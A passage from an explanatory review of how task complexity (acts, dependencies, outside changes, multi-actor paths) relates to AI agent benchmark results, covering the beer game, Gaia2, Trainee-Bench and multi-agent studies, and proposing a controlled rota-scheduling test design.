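Here α is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and w is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. Orders can't be negative. Suppose a player is 12 cases short, tries to correct the whole shortfall at once (α = 1), and places three weekly orders before the first delivery. If w = 1, the player orders 12 extra cases once and then waits, but if w = 0, the player orders 12 extra cases in each of the three weeks, 36 in total. Sterman compares a player who ignores the beer on order to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come yet.

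The average w among the players was 0.34. In this example, that gives extra orders of 12, 7.9 and 5.2 cases, which together are about twice what the player needs. On average, the rule accounts for 71 per cent of the variation in a player's orders. The benchmark uses the same rule with w = 1 and α = 1, so the players could have cut their costs greatly without more information or more steps.

The game is very simple by Wood's count. Each week, a player performs one act using a few cues, such as the stock, the latest incoming order and the beer not yet delivered. The number of cues stays the same, so Wood's dynamic complexity is zero, even though a player's stock swings by an average of 75 cases.

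The factory's results suggest that delay itself matters. The factory had the highest peak order but spent no more than the retailer. It waits a short, fixed time for its beer, while the other players wait longer whenever their supplier runs out. The evidence is only suggestive, because the positions also differ in other ways and Sterman ran no version without delays.

After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch customer demand. Most drew it rising steeply and then falling, although it had stayed at eight cases since week 5. They had mistaken changes the players caused for changes from outside, and many thought better forecasts would have helped. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all players how likely each level of demand was, but the bullwhip effect remained. Practice is more useful than this information. Fu and Gonzalez found that people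 improved significantly when they played repeatedly.

### A clock that runs while the agent works

Meta built Gaia2 to include changes that the agent does not cause, which most agent benchmarks lack. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The clock keeps running while the model produces its answer, so a slow agent can miss a deadline.

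*SCLATE* (2026), a paper on software for training and testing agents, explains that events in Gaia2 begin either at a set time or in response to something on the phone. In one scenario, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend and must update the calendar if the friend replies with a different time. In another, it asks colleagues who will order a taxi and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

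The agent's action partly causes the friend's reply, but the test author wrote that reply in advance. A program also compares the agent's actions with a list of required ones and ends the scenario if the agent fails a check. This makes scoring reliable, but it means the agent seldom has to deal with the later effects of its mistakes. Gaia2 therefore mainly tests how agents handle changes they did not cause.

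The scores below are percentages of scenarios passed. "High" and "minimal" refer to how much reasoning GPT-5 does before it answers.

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 |
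| Kimi-K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 |

Execution scenarios require a long series of changes to the phone's contents, and Search scenarios require finding information. All five models do worse when they have to adapt to new events, but Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi-K2 do even worse on Ambiguity, where the main problem is an unclear or impossible instruction. Change is only one of several things that make these scenarios hard. The categories also contain different scenarios, which may differ in length.

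For the Time category, Froger and colleagues repeated the scenarios without counting the time the model spent generating its answers. GPT-5 (high)'s score rose from 0 to 34.4 per cent, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1 to 26.7 per cent. Slow responses therefore account for half of the gap between GPT-5's Time and Execution scores, and for a little over a third of Claude's. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the scaffold performs one action at a time, while some scenarios require several almost at once.

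Gaia2 also repeats some of its scenarios with added noise, such as spam emails and tools that fail at random. GPT-5 (high) passed 35.4 per cent of these, compared with an average of 48.2 per cent over the five categories in the table. This comparison comes closer to testing how disruption affects performance on the same task, but only some scenarios were repeated, and a broken tool is a different problem from new information.

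In June 2026, GPT-5 (high) still led Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* with an overall score of 42.1 per cent, but the leaderboard had no entries later than September 2025. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for single agents and for systems that divide the work among several agents. The tests used 128 scenarios, 32 in each of four categories.

| Model and scaffold | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Time |
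|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, single agent | 50.0 | 84.4 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, AutoAgents | 25.0 | 46.9 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, single agent | 37.5 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoAgents | 21.9 | 53.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, POrchestra | 59.4 | 87.5 | 46.9 | 28.1 |

As a single agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 12 of 32 scenarios in Execution and the same number in Adaptability. AutoAgents, which fixes the agents' roles before the work starts, passed no Adaptability scenarios with either model, but passed about half of the Search scenarios. POrchestra, Feng and colleagues' own system, lets an agent stop partway and ask for a new goal or new tools, and it did best on Adaptability. The effect of an outside change therefore depends heavily on whether the scaffold allows the plan to change.

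### Several workplace tasks at once

Trainee-Bench (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026, *The Agent's First Day*) gives an agent the role of a new intern in a simulated office. It has 50 scenarios, each with two to six tasks, such as checking transactions or planning an advertising campaign. The agent may have to drop one task to attend a meeting, and it has to find passwords, manuals and other clues by searching files or asking simulated colleagues.

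The success rate is the share of individual tasks that the agent completes. If the tasks don't interfere with one another, this share should stay about the same as the number of tasks grows.

| Model | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 4 tasks | 5 tasks | 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 47% | 48% | 36% | 36% |
| Grok-4 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 24% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 10% | 13% | 15% | 14% |
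| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25% | 17% | 35% | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20% | 23% | 35% | 23% | 21% |

Fu and colleagues attribute the fall for Gemini 3 Flash to frequent switching between tasks and uncertainty about time. They find no strong relation for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5.1. The fall itself is uncertain. If there are ten scenarios of each size, the first column covers only 20 tasks, and a gap as large as that between 50 and 36 per cent would arise by chance about one time in four. The paper also gives Gemini 3 Flash an overall success rate of 35 per cent, lower than all five rates that should average to it, so some of these figures must come from different runs or contain an error.

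Lost context could also explain the fall. When the record of a run grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with a summary, which can leave out a detail the agent needs later. The scaffold would summarize longer runs more often, even if nothing in the office changed. Gemini 3 Flash took an average of 90 steps per scenario, compared with 29 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 23 for GPT-5.1.

The kind of task matters much more than the number of tasks. Fu and colleagues sorted the tasks into easy and hard, and Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 each completed 37 per cent of the easy tasks and 8 per cent of the hard ones. For Claude 4 Sonnet, these rates imply an AUC of about 0.70 for the easy/hard label, while the number of tasks has an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the number of tasks has an AUC of only about 0.56. The comparison somewhat favours the label because the sorting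 considered average steps and tool use, which may have come from agents' own runs.

Missing information and poor planning seem to explain more of the models' failures than interruptions and other changes during a task do. All six models that Fu and colleagues compared by type of task scored higher on tasks that involve stopping work for a scheduled event than on tasks that involve finding hidden clues. When people gave GPT-4o hints on some of the hard tasks, its average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83.

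Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks in Trainee-Bench lack complex causal links. An agent may learn about a new assignment at a meeting, but a poor decision in the morning rarely creates extra work in the afternoon. Like Gaia2, the benchmark reveals little about how agents handle changes they cause themselves.

### Language models in the beer game

A test of self-caused change has to let the effects of early decisions build up. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. *ARE* (2025), Meta's paper introducing Gaia2, notes that time in Vending-Bench advances only when the agent acts, and that customers' purchases arrive in one batch each morning. The beer game also waits for each player's order, so slow responses can't explain bad results in either test.

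In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play all four positions in the beer game. They ran each model 30 times for 25 simulated weeks.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
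| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

On average, the newer reasoning models had lower costs than the more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 per cent lower and Qwen-3 4B's were 77 per cent lower. The comparison is approximate because the two percentages imply different student costs, about 5,900 and 6,900. Older models' costs were roughly twice the students'. These costs can't be compared with Sterman's because his games ran for longer.

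Costs differed widely between runs. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average, although the rules and customer demand were the same each time. In a closer analysis of Qwen-3 4B, Long and colleagues found that its orders varied more from run to run as the weeks went by. A slightly larger order in an early week changes the stock, which changes later orders, so the differences between runs grow.

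Random slips don't seem to be the main cause. Long and colleagues had the model answer each ordering question 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the variation between runs remained. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy. For example, the models overreact to shortages or neglect beer already on its way. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) likewise cites earlier research reporting that language models, like people, fail to count all of the beer on order.

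Weak evidence suggests that losing track of earlier orders was not the models' main problem. If it had been, telling them how much beer was on its way should have helped, but Long and colleagues found that sharing such figures brought little benefit and often made the swings worse. A limit on spending worked better, cutting average costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. It blocked the large orders that models placed when they ran out of stock, before those orders could cause a surplus.

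### Allowing for length

A task with more changes usually takes more steps too, so a fair test of dynamic complexity has to compare tasks of similar length. Feng and colleagues grouped Gaia2 scenarios by length, measured as the fewest actions in any successful run, and separately by the number of outside events still to come. POrchestra's advantage over the other systems was clearer on longer scenarios, and its largest relative advantage was on scenarios with two such events. Because the two groupings are separate, the scenarios with more events may also have been longer. Grouping the same runs by both length and number of events would show whether the events lower success on their own.

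Feng and colleagues also changed tasks directly by removing an agent's access to a tool at a random moment. With POrchestra, the agents recovered in 92 per cent of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. The experiment compares ways of recovering and doesn't measure how much the change lowers success. In another test, a scaffold that reviewed the plan more often did better on Adaptability scenarios but could do worse overall. The reviews interrupted the work, so they could cause failures on tasks where nothing changed.

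Researchers have not yet shown that dynamic complexity from outside changes predicts failure after controlling for task length. Slow responses explain much of the poor performance on Gaia2's Time scenarios, and lost context may explain some of the decline on Trainee-Bench. METR's messiness score combines several factors, so it can't answer the question either.

The case is stronger for change caused by decisions inside the system. By week 15 of the beer game, the retailer and the factory have each placed the same number of orders. When Qwen-3 4B played both positions, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, while the factory's differed widely. The length of the run and the speed of the model can't explain this difference, because they were the same for both positions. The retailer was responding to fixed customer demand, while the factory was responding to orders that three other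 copies of the model had already distorted. The two jobs would score almost the same on Wood's index, because both players choose one number each week from the same few cues.

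## Tasks shared among several interdependent actors

In the beer game, one player's orders are the demand the next player has to fill, but Wood's index scores the four jobs separately and has no term for which actor performs each action. In *Task Complexity: Extending a Core Concept*, Hærem, Pentland and Miller (2015) revised the concept of task complexity to cover tasks with several actors. They describe a task as a network of actions and information cues, each handled by a particular actor, and measure its complexity by the number of paths through the network.

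A path is one possible sequence of actions from the start of a task to its end. Goh and Pentland (2018), in *Towards a dynamic theory of enacted complexity*, explain that the actor is part of each action, so "the manager phones the agency" and "the deputy phones the agency" are two different actions. This doesn't add paths if each person has a separate set of jobs, but if several people can do the same jobs, the number of paths can grow very quickly.

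Researchers rarely used Wood's original framework in full, which is part of the case for revising it. Among more than 700 studies that cited Wood or Campbell, Hærem and colleagues found only one that measured all three of Wood's kinds of complexity. The most common approach was to count acts and ignore the rest.

### Ten steps with one path or 1,024

Suppose rebuilding the clinic's rota takes ten steps, each needing the result of the one before. If the manager does all ten, there is one path. With one cue per step, Wood's index gives 10 for component complexity and 9 for coordinative complexity, which measures the dependencies between steps. Coordinative complexity counts double, so the total is 10 + 2 × 9 = 28.

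Now suppose that a deputy can also do any of the steps. There are two options at step 1, two at step 2 and so on, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths. Wood's total is still 28, because the acts and their dependencies haven't changed. The number of possible actions grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the number of paths grows exponentially:

| Steps | Possible actions with two people | Paths |
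|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 22 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 |

If a third person can do every step too, the ten-step task has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths. Goh and Pentland point out that this agrees with an old observation about software projects, that adding people can make them more complex. (These examples leave out the information cues, which Hærem and colleagues include in the network.)

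A task with many paths isn't necessarily difficult. A ten-step task with two methods for each step has 1,024 paths. If each method works 95 per cent of the time and an agent can try the second when the first fails, it completes all ten steps 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if it has only one method. But if only one method is right at each step, and the agent has to guess and can't go back, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. Campbell's typology allows for this difference, which a path count leaves out.

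A task with a low path count can also be hard. In a network made up only of actions, a strict chain of 1,000 steps has one path, the same as a chain of two. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would almost never finish the longer chain.

### Estimating complexity from records of work

In *From actions to paths to patterning*, Goh and Pentland (2019) applied path counting to a team of 8 to 15 people who were making a video game about resisting peer pressure. They took 2,428 completed tasks from the team's daily schedules and sorted them by the person's role, such as art or design, and the type of work, such as building or testing. The program ThreadNet then linked each combination of role and work to the one that came next, and each distinct link is a handoff. The team worked in three-week periods, and Goh and Pentland built a separate network for each of eleven periods.

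Counting every path in a large network takes too long even for a computer, so they estimated the number:

Estimated paths = 10^(0.08 × (handoffs − actions + 1))

The constant 0.08 comes from fitting the formula to thousands of simulated networks whose paths could be counted. The complexity index is the base-10 logarithm of the formula's result, so one extra point means ten times as many paths.

| Period | Kinds of action | Handoffs | Complexity index |
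|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | 87 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 17 | 47 | 1.52 |
| 7 | 21 | 86 | 4.32 |
| 8 | 21 | 106 | 5.76 |
| 9 | 18 | 66 | 3.12 |

Between periods 4 and 5, the number of kinds of action stayed at 17, but the estimated number of paths fell from about 44,000 to 33. The team had to deliver a prototype at the end of period 5 and spent most of its time building. In period 8, with the deadline for final features approaching, work kept moving back and forth between the designers and people at later stages, such as sound. A count of acts would have missed both changes. (The table's handoffs give higher values in the formula, 5.68 and 2.48 for periods 4 and 5. The published index may leave out handoffs from one kind of action to itself, which can't create new paths.)

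The formula is correct for the ten-step chain, which has 10 actions and 9 handoffs, but it can be far off for a network of a different shape. With two options at each step, there are 20 actions and 36 handoffs, and the formula gives 23 paths instead of 1,024. The estimates also include many paths that nobody followed. The estimate for period 8 is about 575,000 paths, although the team completed only 2,428 tasks in all eleven periods. But the method also puts simultaneous tasks in a single order, which Goh and Pentland think probably understates complexity.

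The project's problems partly caused its high complexity. When a design didn't work, programmers and artists had to redo their parts, which added handoffs. When the team fell behind, it cut features, and the number of handoffs dropped. The game came out late, but its average ratings were still at least four stars out of five. Goh and Pentland describe how complexity rose and fell in only one project, which isn't enough to show that complexity predicts failure.

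### Rating a task before anyone has tried it

The 2018 paper holds that "a task only exists when it is being carried out" and compares a task to the wind, which exists only while blowing. Taken literally, this would make it impossible to rate a task before the first attempt.

Enacted complexity is measured from the work as people or agents did it. Using it would also bring back the circularity in Wang and colleagues' step counts, because a run that is going badly can produce extra handoffs. Enacted complexity could help a developer work out where a run went wrong, but nobody could use it to predict that run.

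Goh and Pentland object to separating the task from the performer in shared work such as game design, where nobody knows the steps in advance. They accept the separation when one person follows a clear script. Hærem and colleagues say that researchers can use path counts to compare an idealised description of a task with what people did. A tester could therefore count the paths in a written procedure before a run and in the record of the agent's actions afterwards.

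If a task has no procedure, the tester could build the network from records of successful attempts by other people or agents. However, each action includes the actor who performs it, so a network built from three nurses' work cannot be used directly to score the task for a team of five agents.

### When groups of people beat individuals

There is some evidence that task ratings made in advance can predict how well people work together. *The Task Space* combines five older ways of classifying tasks into 24 dimensions, each defined by a question, such as whether the task has an objectively correct answer or whether people can usefully work on separate parts. A panel of 121 online workers rated 102 tasks, taken from published experiments, on 23 of the dimensions, and the researchers rated the tasks on the remaining one.

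None of the dimensions is a count of steps or dependencies. The researchers wanted ratings that apply to every version of a task, and Wood's counts change from one version to the next. They handled complexity separately, by making easy, medium and hard versions of each task in their experiment. In a task about assigning students to rooms, for instance, the harder versions had more students, rooms and constraints.

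In the experiment, 1,231 people worked on a selection of 20 tasks, either alone or in groups of three or six. The researchers compared each group with the same number of people who worked alone. Groups did better than a randomly chosen individual on 19 of the 20 tasks. They beat the best individual on only 5 tasks, and in 26 per cent of the 120 combinations of task, version and group size. Compared with the best individual, groups ranged from three times worse to 60 per cent better.

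Greater complexity increased groups' advantage over a randomly chosen individual when they assigned rooms but reduced it in Whac-a-Mole, a game of hitting targets as they pop up. A single complexity score would therefore be a poor guide for a manager deciding whether to use a team.

The 24 dimensions predicted the groups' advantage more accurately. The researchers fitted a model based on them to the results of 15 tasks and tested it on the other five. Its errors were substantially smaller than those of models based on one influential older classification, and than those of a baseline that ignored the tasks' features. The test covered only five short laboratory tasks, and a group can beat every individual and still get the answer wrong. But the ratings came from descriptions of the tasks, so they avoid the circularity of enacted complexity. They also show that at least part of what matters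 for teamwork can be known before the work starts.

### Teams of AI agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, asked when a team of AI agents does better than one agent. They compared five arrangements:

| Arrangement | How the agents work |
|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything |
| Independent | Several agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without checking them |
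| Centralised | A lead agent divides the work and combines the results |
| Decentralised | The agents debate over several rounds to reach a consensus |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs the others, who can also message each other |

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in these arrangements on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. They gave every arrangement the same tools and tried to match total computation, so each member of a team had less computation than an agent working alone.

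The table shows the average success rates of single agents and centralised teams. The complexity score is Kim and colleagues' own rating of each benchmark from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Complexity score | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 0.000 | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.255 | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Finance-Agent | 0.407 | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
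| Terminal-Bench | 0.414 | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
| PlanCraft | 0.419 | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.839 | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |

Finance-Agent consists of questions that a junior analyst might answer. The work is easy to divide because one agent can study a company's official filings while another reads the news about it. PlanCraft requires agents to make objects in the game Minecraft, where each step usually depends on the one before. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the materials and made the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the materials check to another, although both were instantly available, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

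On PlanCraft, all four kinds of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a task divides into parallel parts and do harm when its steps must be done in order. The examples make this plausible, but PlanCraft also left less room for improvement, since single agents succeeded on 57 per cent of its tasks and only 35 per cent of Finance-Agent tasks. The paper's most reliable finding is that extra agents help less once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time.

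Room to improve can't be the whole explanation either. Single agents had success rates between 32 and 35 per cent on three benchmarks, and centralised teams changed these by +81, 0 and −19 per cent. (The last figure is uncertain, because Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contributed only 20 tasks each.)

Coordination can't explain all of the losses on PlanCraft. The independent teams scored lowest, at 17 per cent, although their members didn't exchange messages or wait for each other. Much of that loss may have come from giving each agent a smaller budget or from combining their outputs without checking them. Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates of extra work, based on the records of the runs. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

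The complexity score is meant to reflect how strictly the steps depend on one another and how much the situation changes during the task. It tracks teams' losses on the benchmarks poorly, even though Kim and colleagues based it partly on those losses. The rank correlation between a benchmark's score and the centralised team's loss is only 0.14, and Finance-Agent and PlanCraft have nearly the same score despite opposite results. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and say that what matters is whether the task can be divided, but they don't score this separately.

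Their formula for predicting success rates doesn't include dependency. Its two task properties are the number of tools and the single agent's success rate. The other inputs are the model's general ability, the number of agents and measures of coordination, such as messages per turn. On combinations left out of the fit, the formula explained 37 per cent of the variation in success. A simpler formula with only ability, number of tools and number of agents explained 36 per cent, so the coordination measures added almost nothing to its accuracy.

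The formula was better at choosing an arrangement. It picked the best of the five in 87 per cent of held-out cases, compared with 20 per cent for guessing and 54 per cent for a rule based on the model's ability alone. But the held-out cases came from the same six benchmarks, so the formula had already used other models' results on similar tasks. Kim and colleagues also tested it on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It chose the hybrid team for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time. A manager with a new kind of task would have even less information, because the formula needs the single agent's success rate before it can recommend an arrangement.

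### Four levels of complexity

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, made dependency part of the task levels themselves. A language model judged the teams' solutions on a scale from 0.25 to 1. These are the average scores for teams of 32 or 64 agents, all running GPT-4.1-mini:

| Level | Description | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One field, 3–5 steps, no dependencies | 0.986 |
| 2 | Two fields, 5–10 steps, knowledge to combine | 0.992 |
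| 3 | Three or more fields, 10–20 steps, phases that depend on earlier ones | 0.948 |
| 4 | Three or more fields, conflicting interests, incomplete information, no single correct answer | 0.614 |

Adding dependent phases lowered quality by only 0.044, even though the number of steps also doubled. The drop from level 3 to level 4 was more than seven times as large. This suggests that conflicting interests, which Wood's index doesn't measure, and missing information reduce quality far more than dependency does.

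The evidence is limited because each level changes several things at once. The tasks were also artificial, and quality is hard to judge when there is no correct answer. A model judge may give a low score to a sensible compromise between a chief executive and a finance director because it differs from the one the model would have produced.

Dochkina also gave the same level 3 tasks to teams of 16 agents under two arrangements. In the first, a coordinator assigned roles and the other agents worked in parallel. In the second, the agents worked in a fixed order, saw what earlier agents had finished, and chose their own roles.

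| Model | Coordinator | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.767 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.738 | 0.829 |
| GLM-5 | 0.713 | 0.800 |

The arrangement changed quality by about 0.09 to 0.11, roughly twice the effect of moving from level 2 to level 3 in the other experiment, although the models and team sizes differ. Working in order should suit tasks whose phases depend on one another, because an agent planning phase two can read the finished phase one. To confirm this explanation, Dochkina would need to compare the same arrangements on level 1 tasks, where working in order should help much less.

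### Dependencies in the task and in the team

These results don't show that dependency alone predicts failure. Single agents did better on PlanCraft, which requires steps in a strict order, than on Finance-Agent, whose tasks divide easily. Dependency seems more useful for predicting what happens when several agents share a task, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Dochkina varied dependency while keeping everything else the same.

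Some dependencies are part of the task itself. In the Minecraft example, no number of agents can build the wall before the materials are in place. The number of handoffs between agents also depends on how the work is divided. Dochkina's measurements show that dependencies between agents need not match those in the task. The longest chain of agents relying on one another averaged 1.22 on level 1 tasks, which were designed to have no dependencies, and 1.06 on level 2 tasks.

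The ten-step rota shows why the division matters. If one agent does steps 1 to 5 and another does steps 6 to 10, they have to pass one result between them. If they alternate steps, they have to pass nine. Suppose that each transfer has a 5 per cent chance of losing a detail the next agent needs, and that the agents make no other mistakes. The team that divides the steps into two blocks then succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and the team that alternates succeeds 63 per cent of the time. Wood's total is 28 for both teams, and the path count is one for both because each step has one assigned agent.

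Counting the dependencies that cross from one agent to another would distinguish the two teams. A tester could do this before the run, using a list of the task's dependencies and a plan for dividing the work. When agents choose their own roles as they go, as in Dochkina's fixed-order teams, the tester can count these dependencies only after the agents have finished.

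## An evaluation designed around component, coordinative and dynamic complexity

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues argued that AI researchers could not change one feature of a task while holding the rest fixed. An aeronautical engineer, by contrast, can raise only the wind speed in a simulation and see how the aeroplane behaves. They wanted a theory for breaking tasks into parts, estimating the time and resources each needs, and building variants that differ in known ways. Researchers could then compare systems tested on different tasks. They only sketched such a theory, and only for physical tasks.

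Ten years later, benchmark designers still tend to change several things at once when they make a task harder. In *Agentick* (2026), the harder levels of an obstacle game have more obstacles, faster movement and a larger grid. Across the benchmark's 37 tasks, average success falls from 55 per cent on the easiest level to 17 per cent on the hardest, but the scores don't show which change is responsible. *LiveClawBench* labels its tasks with separate complexity factors. Agents score 11.6 points lower on tasks that depend on several services, and 17.0 points lower when the environment changes during the run. But these comparisons are between different tasks, which may also differ in length or subject.

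*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a more controlled test. Performance fell gradually as tasks became more complex, but much more sharply as workflow rules became more complex, for example when agents had to follow deeper chains of if-else conditions. Ge and colleagues also suggest building tasks that differ in only one respect.

A hypothetical test based on the clinic's rota could vary the number of acts (4 or 12), dependencies (0 or 6) and changes during the run (0 or 3), giving eight versions. Nobody has run this test.

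### The simplest and most complex versions

The agent fills in a form that assigns Wednesday's duties. Each duty has its own rule for ranking the staff, and the agent must choose the highest-ranked person who is available. Choosing a person for one duty counts as one act.

| | Simplest version | Most complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, dependencies, changes | 4, 0, 0 | 12, 6, 3 |
| Duties to assign | Duties 1 to 4; the other eight are already filled in | All twelve |
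| People to skip, besides anyone absent | Hugo for duty 2; Hugo and Iris for duty 3; Hugo, Iris and Jan for duty 4 | For duties 2 to 4, anyone who already has one of the first four duties |
| Absences | Bea, Carl and Dina are absent from the start | Bea, Carl and Dina become absent after the agent saves duties 1, 2 and 3 respectively |
| Messages after the first three saves | Reminders of absences already in the calendar | News of the absences |

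The first four duties rank the staff as follows:

| Duty | Ranked first | Order in the simplest version | Order in the most complex version | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Injections | Nurse with the fewest hours this week | Amir | Amir | Amir |
| 2. Home visits | Driver who lives nearest | Hugo, Bea, Eva | Amir, Bea, Eva | Eva |
| 3. Locking up | Longest since last turn | Hugo, Iris, Carl, Finn | Amir, Eva, Carl, Finn | Finn |
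| 4. On-call phone | Fewest calls this month | Hugo, Iris, Jan, Dina, Gita | Amir, Eva, Finn, Dina, Gita | Gita |

The most complex version adds eight duties with no dependencies: opening up (earliest start time), checking the fridge (most recent training), ordering supplies (highest spending limit), taking minutes (fewest turns this year), fire warden (latest certificate expiry), interpreting (best language score), teaching the temp (longest service) and collecting the post (desk nearest the door).

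The six dependencies come from the rule against giving anyone two of the first four duties. Duty 2 depends on one earlier choice, duty 3 on two, and duty 4 on three. An agent that forgets any of these choices will pick the wrong person.

### Keeping the factors apart

Dependencies shouldn't add information. In both the simplest and the most complex version, the agent has to skip the same number of people for each duty. The form names these people in the simplest version, while the agent's own earlier choices determine them in the most complex version. If an earlier choice counts as a cue, the versions with four acts have 14 cues and those with twelve have 30, with or without dependencies.

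Changes shouldn't create extra work either. The same three people are absent by the end of every run, so only the timing differs. Reminders give agents in the unchanging versions as many messages to read as those in the changing versions. Bea, Carl and Dina rank low for the other eight duties, so their absence affects only the first four. The form also opens the duties one at a time, so that each change comes at the same point in every run. The drawback is that the agent never has to work out the order, which is part of coordinative complexity, so the design tests only whether it can carry earlier results forward.

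Wood's formula ignores changes of fact like these absences, so it gives all eight versions a dynamic complexity of zero. Changes that the formula did capture would also alter component or coordinative complexity partway through the run. The analysis therefore counts the changes directly.

All eight versions have nearly the same amount of text because the form shows all twelve duties even when eight are already filled in. This avoids the main problem with the scenarios that Doleh and colleagues generated, which was that the scenarios' complexity scores closely tracked their word counts.

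Their method is still useful for producing many different clinics. A language model fills in a template with 14 fields, and a program rejects scenarios that fail its checks. But a scenario can pass if it meets 60 per cent of the structural criteria and scores within one level of the intended complexity, so a scenario meant to be simple may score as moderate. For the rota, the program should reject any task that doesn't have exactly the intended number of acts, dependencies and changes. The same model should also write all eight versions of a clinic, because average complexity varied by model, from 20.2 for Llama 4 Maverick's scenarios to 35.3 for Grok-4's.

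### The statistical model

The analysis can use the simplest item response model, with difficulty calculated from the task's features:

P = σ(θ − β)

β = b₀ + b₁A + b₂D + b₃C + b₁₂AD + b₁₃AC + b₂₃DC + g ln t

Here A, D and C are the numbers of acts, dependencies and changes, and t is the time a skilled person needs. The analyst uses the runs to estimate the weights and each agent's ability, θ, and adjusts for each clinic because some will be harder than others. If b₂₃ is positive, changes do more harm when the acts depend on one another.

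Suppose an agent passes the simplest version 70 per cent of the time, and that adding either six dependencies or three changes lowers this to 55 per cent. With no interaction, the model predicts a 39 per cent pass rate with both. A much lower rate would suggest that each strengthens the other's effect. A higher rate is harder to interpret. If dependencies and changes each independently cause 21 per cent of otherwise successful runs to fail, 43 per cent of runs succeed with both. The model would then show a negative interaction even though neither factor affects the other.

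People take longer to complete a task with twelve acts than one with four, so including human completion time in the model can hide the effect of the extra acts. The analyst should fit the model without time to estimate how much the acts, dependencies and changes affect success, then fit it again with time to test whether their counts predict success beyond what time alone predicts.

The experiment could also test Wood's weights, which the three factory tasks could not. Eight extra duties add 16 cues, and so 16 points to the index. Six dependencies add 12 points, because each counts double. If difficulty rises in proportion to the index, the dependencies should increase difficulty three quarters as much as the extra duties do.

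A simpler theory is that every duty carries the same independent risk of a mistake, and that one mistake fails the run. An agent that passes the simplest version, with four duties, 70 per cent of the time would then pass the twelve-duty version 34 per cent of the time (0.7³), and dependencies would make no difference. If success does fall to 34 per cent with twelve duties, Wood's weights predict that adding dependencies to the four-duty version would lower success from 70 to about 43 per cent. Thórisson and colleagues suggest another measure, the chance that a random performer succeeds. With twelve people to choose from, this is 1 in 20,736 for four duties, with or without dependencies.

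Two levels per factor can't show the shape of an effect. Suppose that going from 4 to 12 acts adds 0.8 to a task's difficulty. If each act adds the same amount, an agent that passes 70 per cent of four-act tasks would pass 6 per cent of 40-act tasks. If difficulty rises with the logarithm of the number of acts, the same agent would pass 30 per cent. To apply the model to longer tasks, researchers would need a third level, such as 36 acts.

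### How many runs the test needs

*Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives this formula for comparing two success rates:

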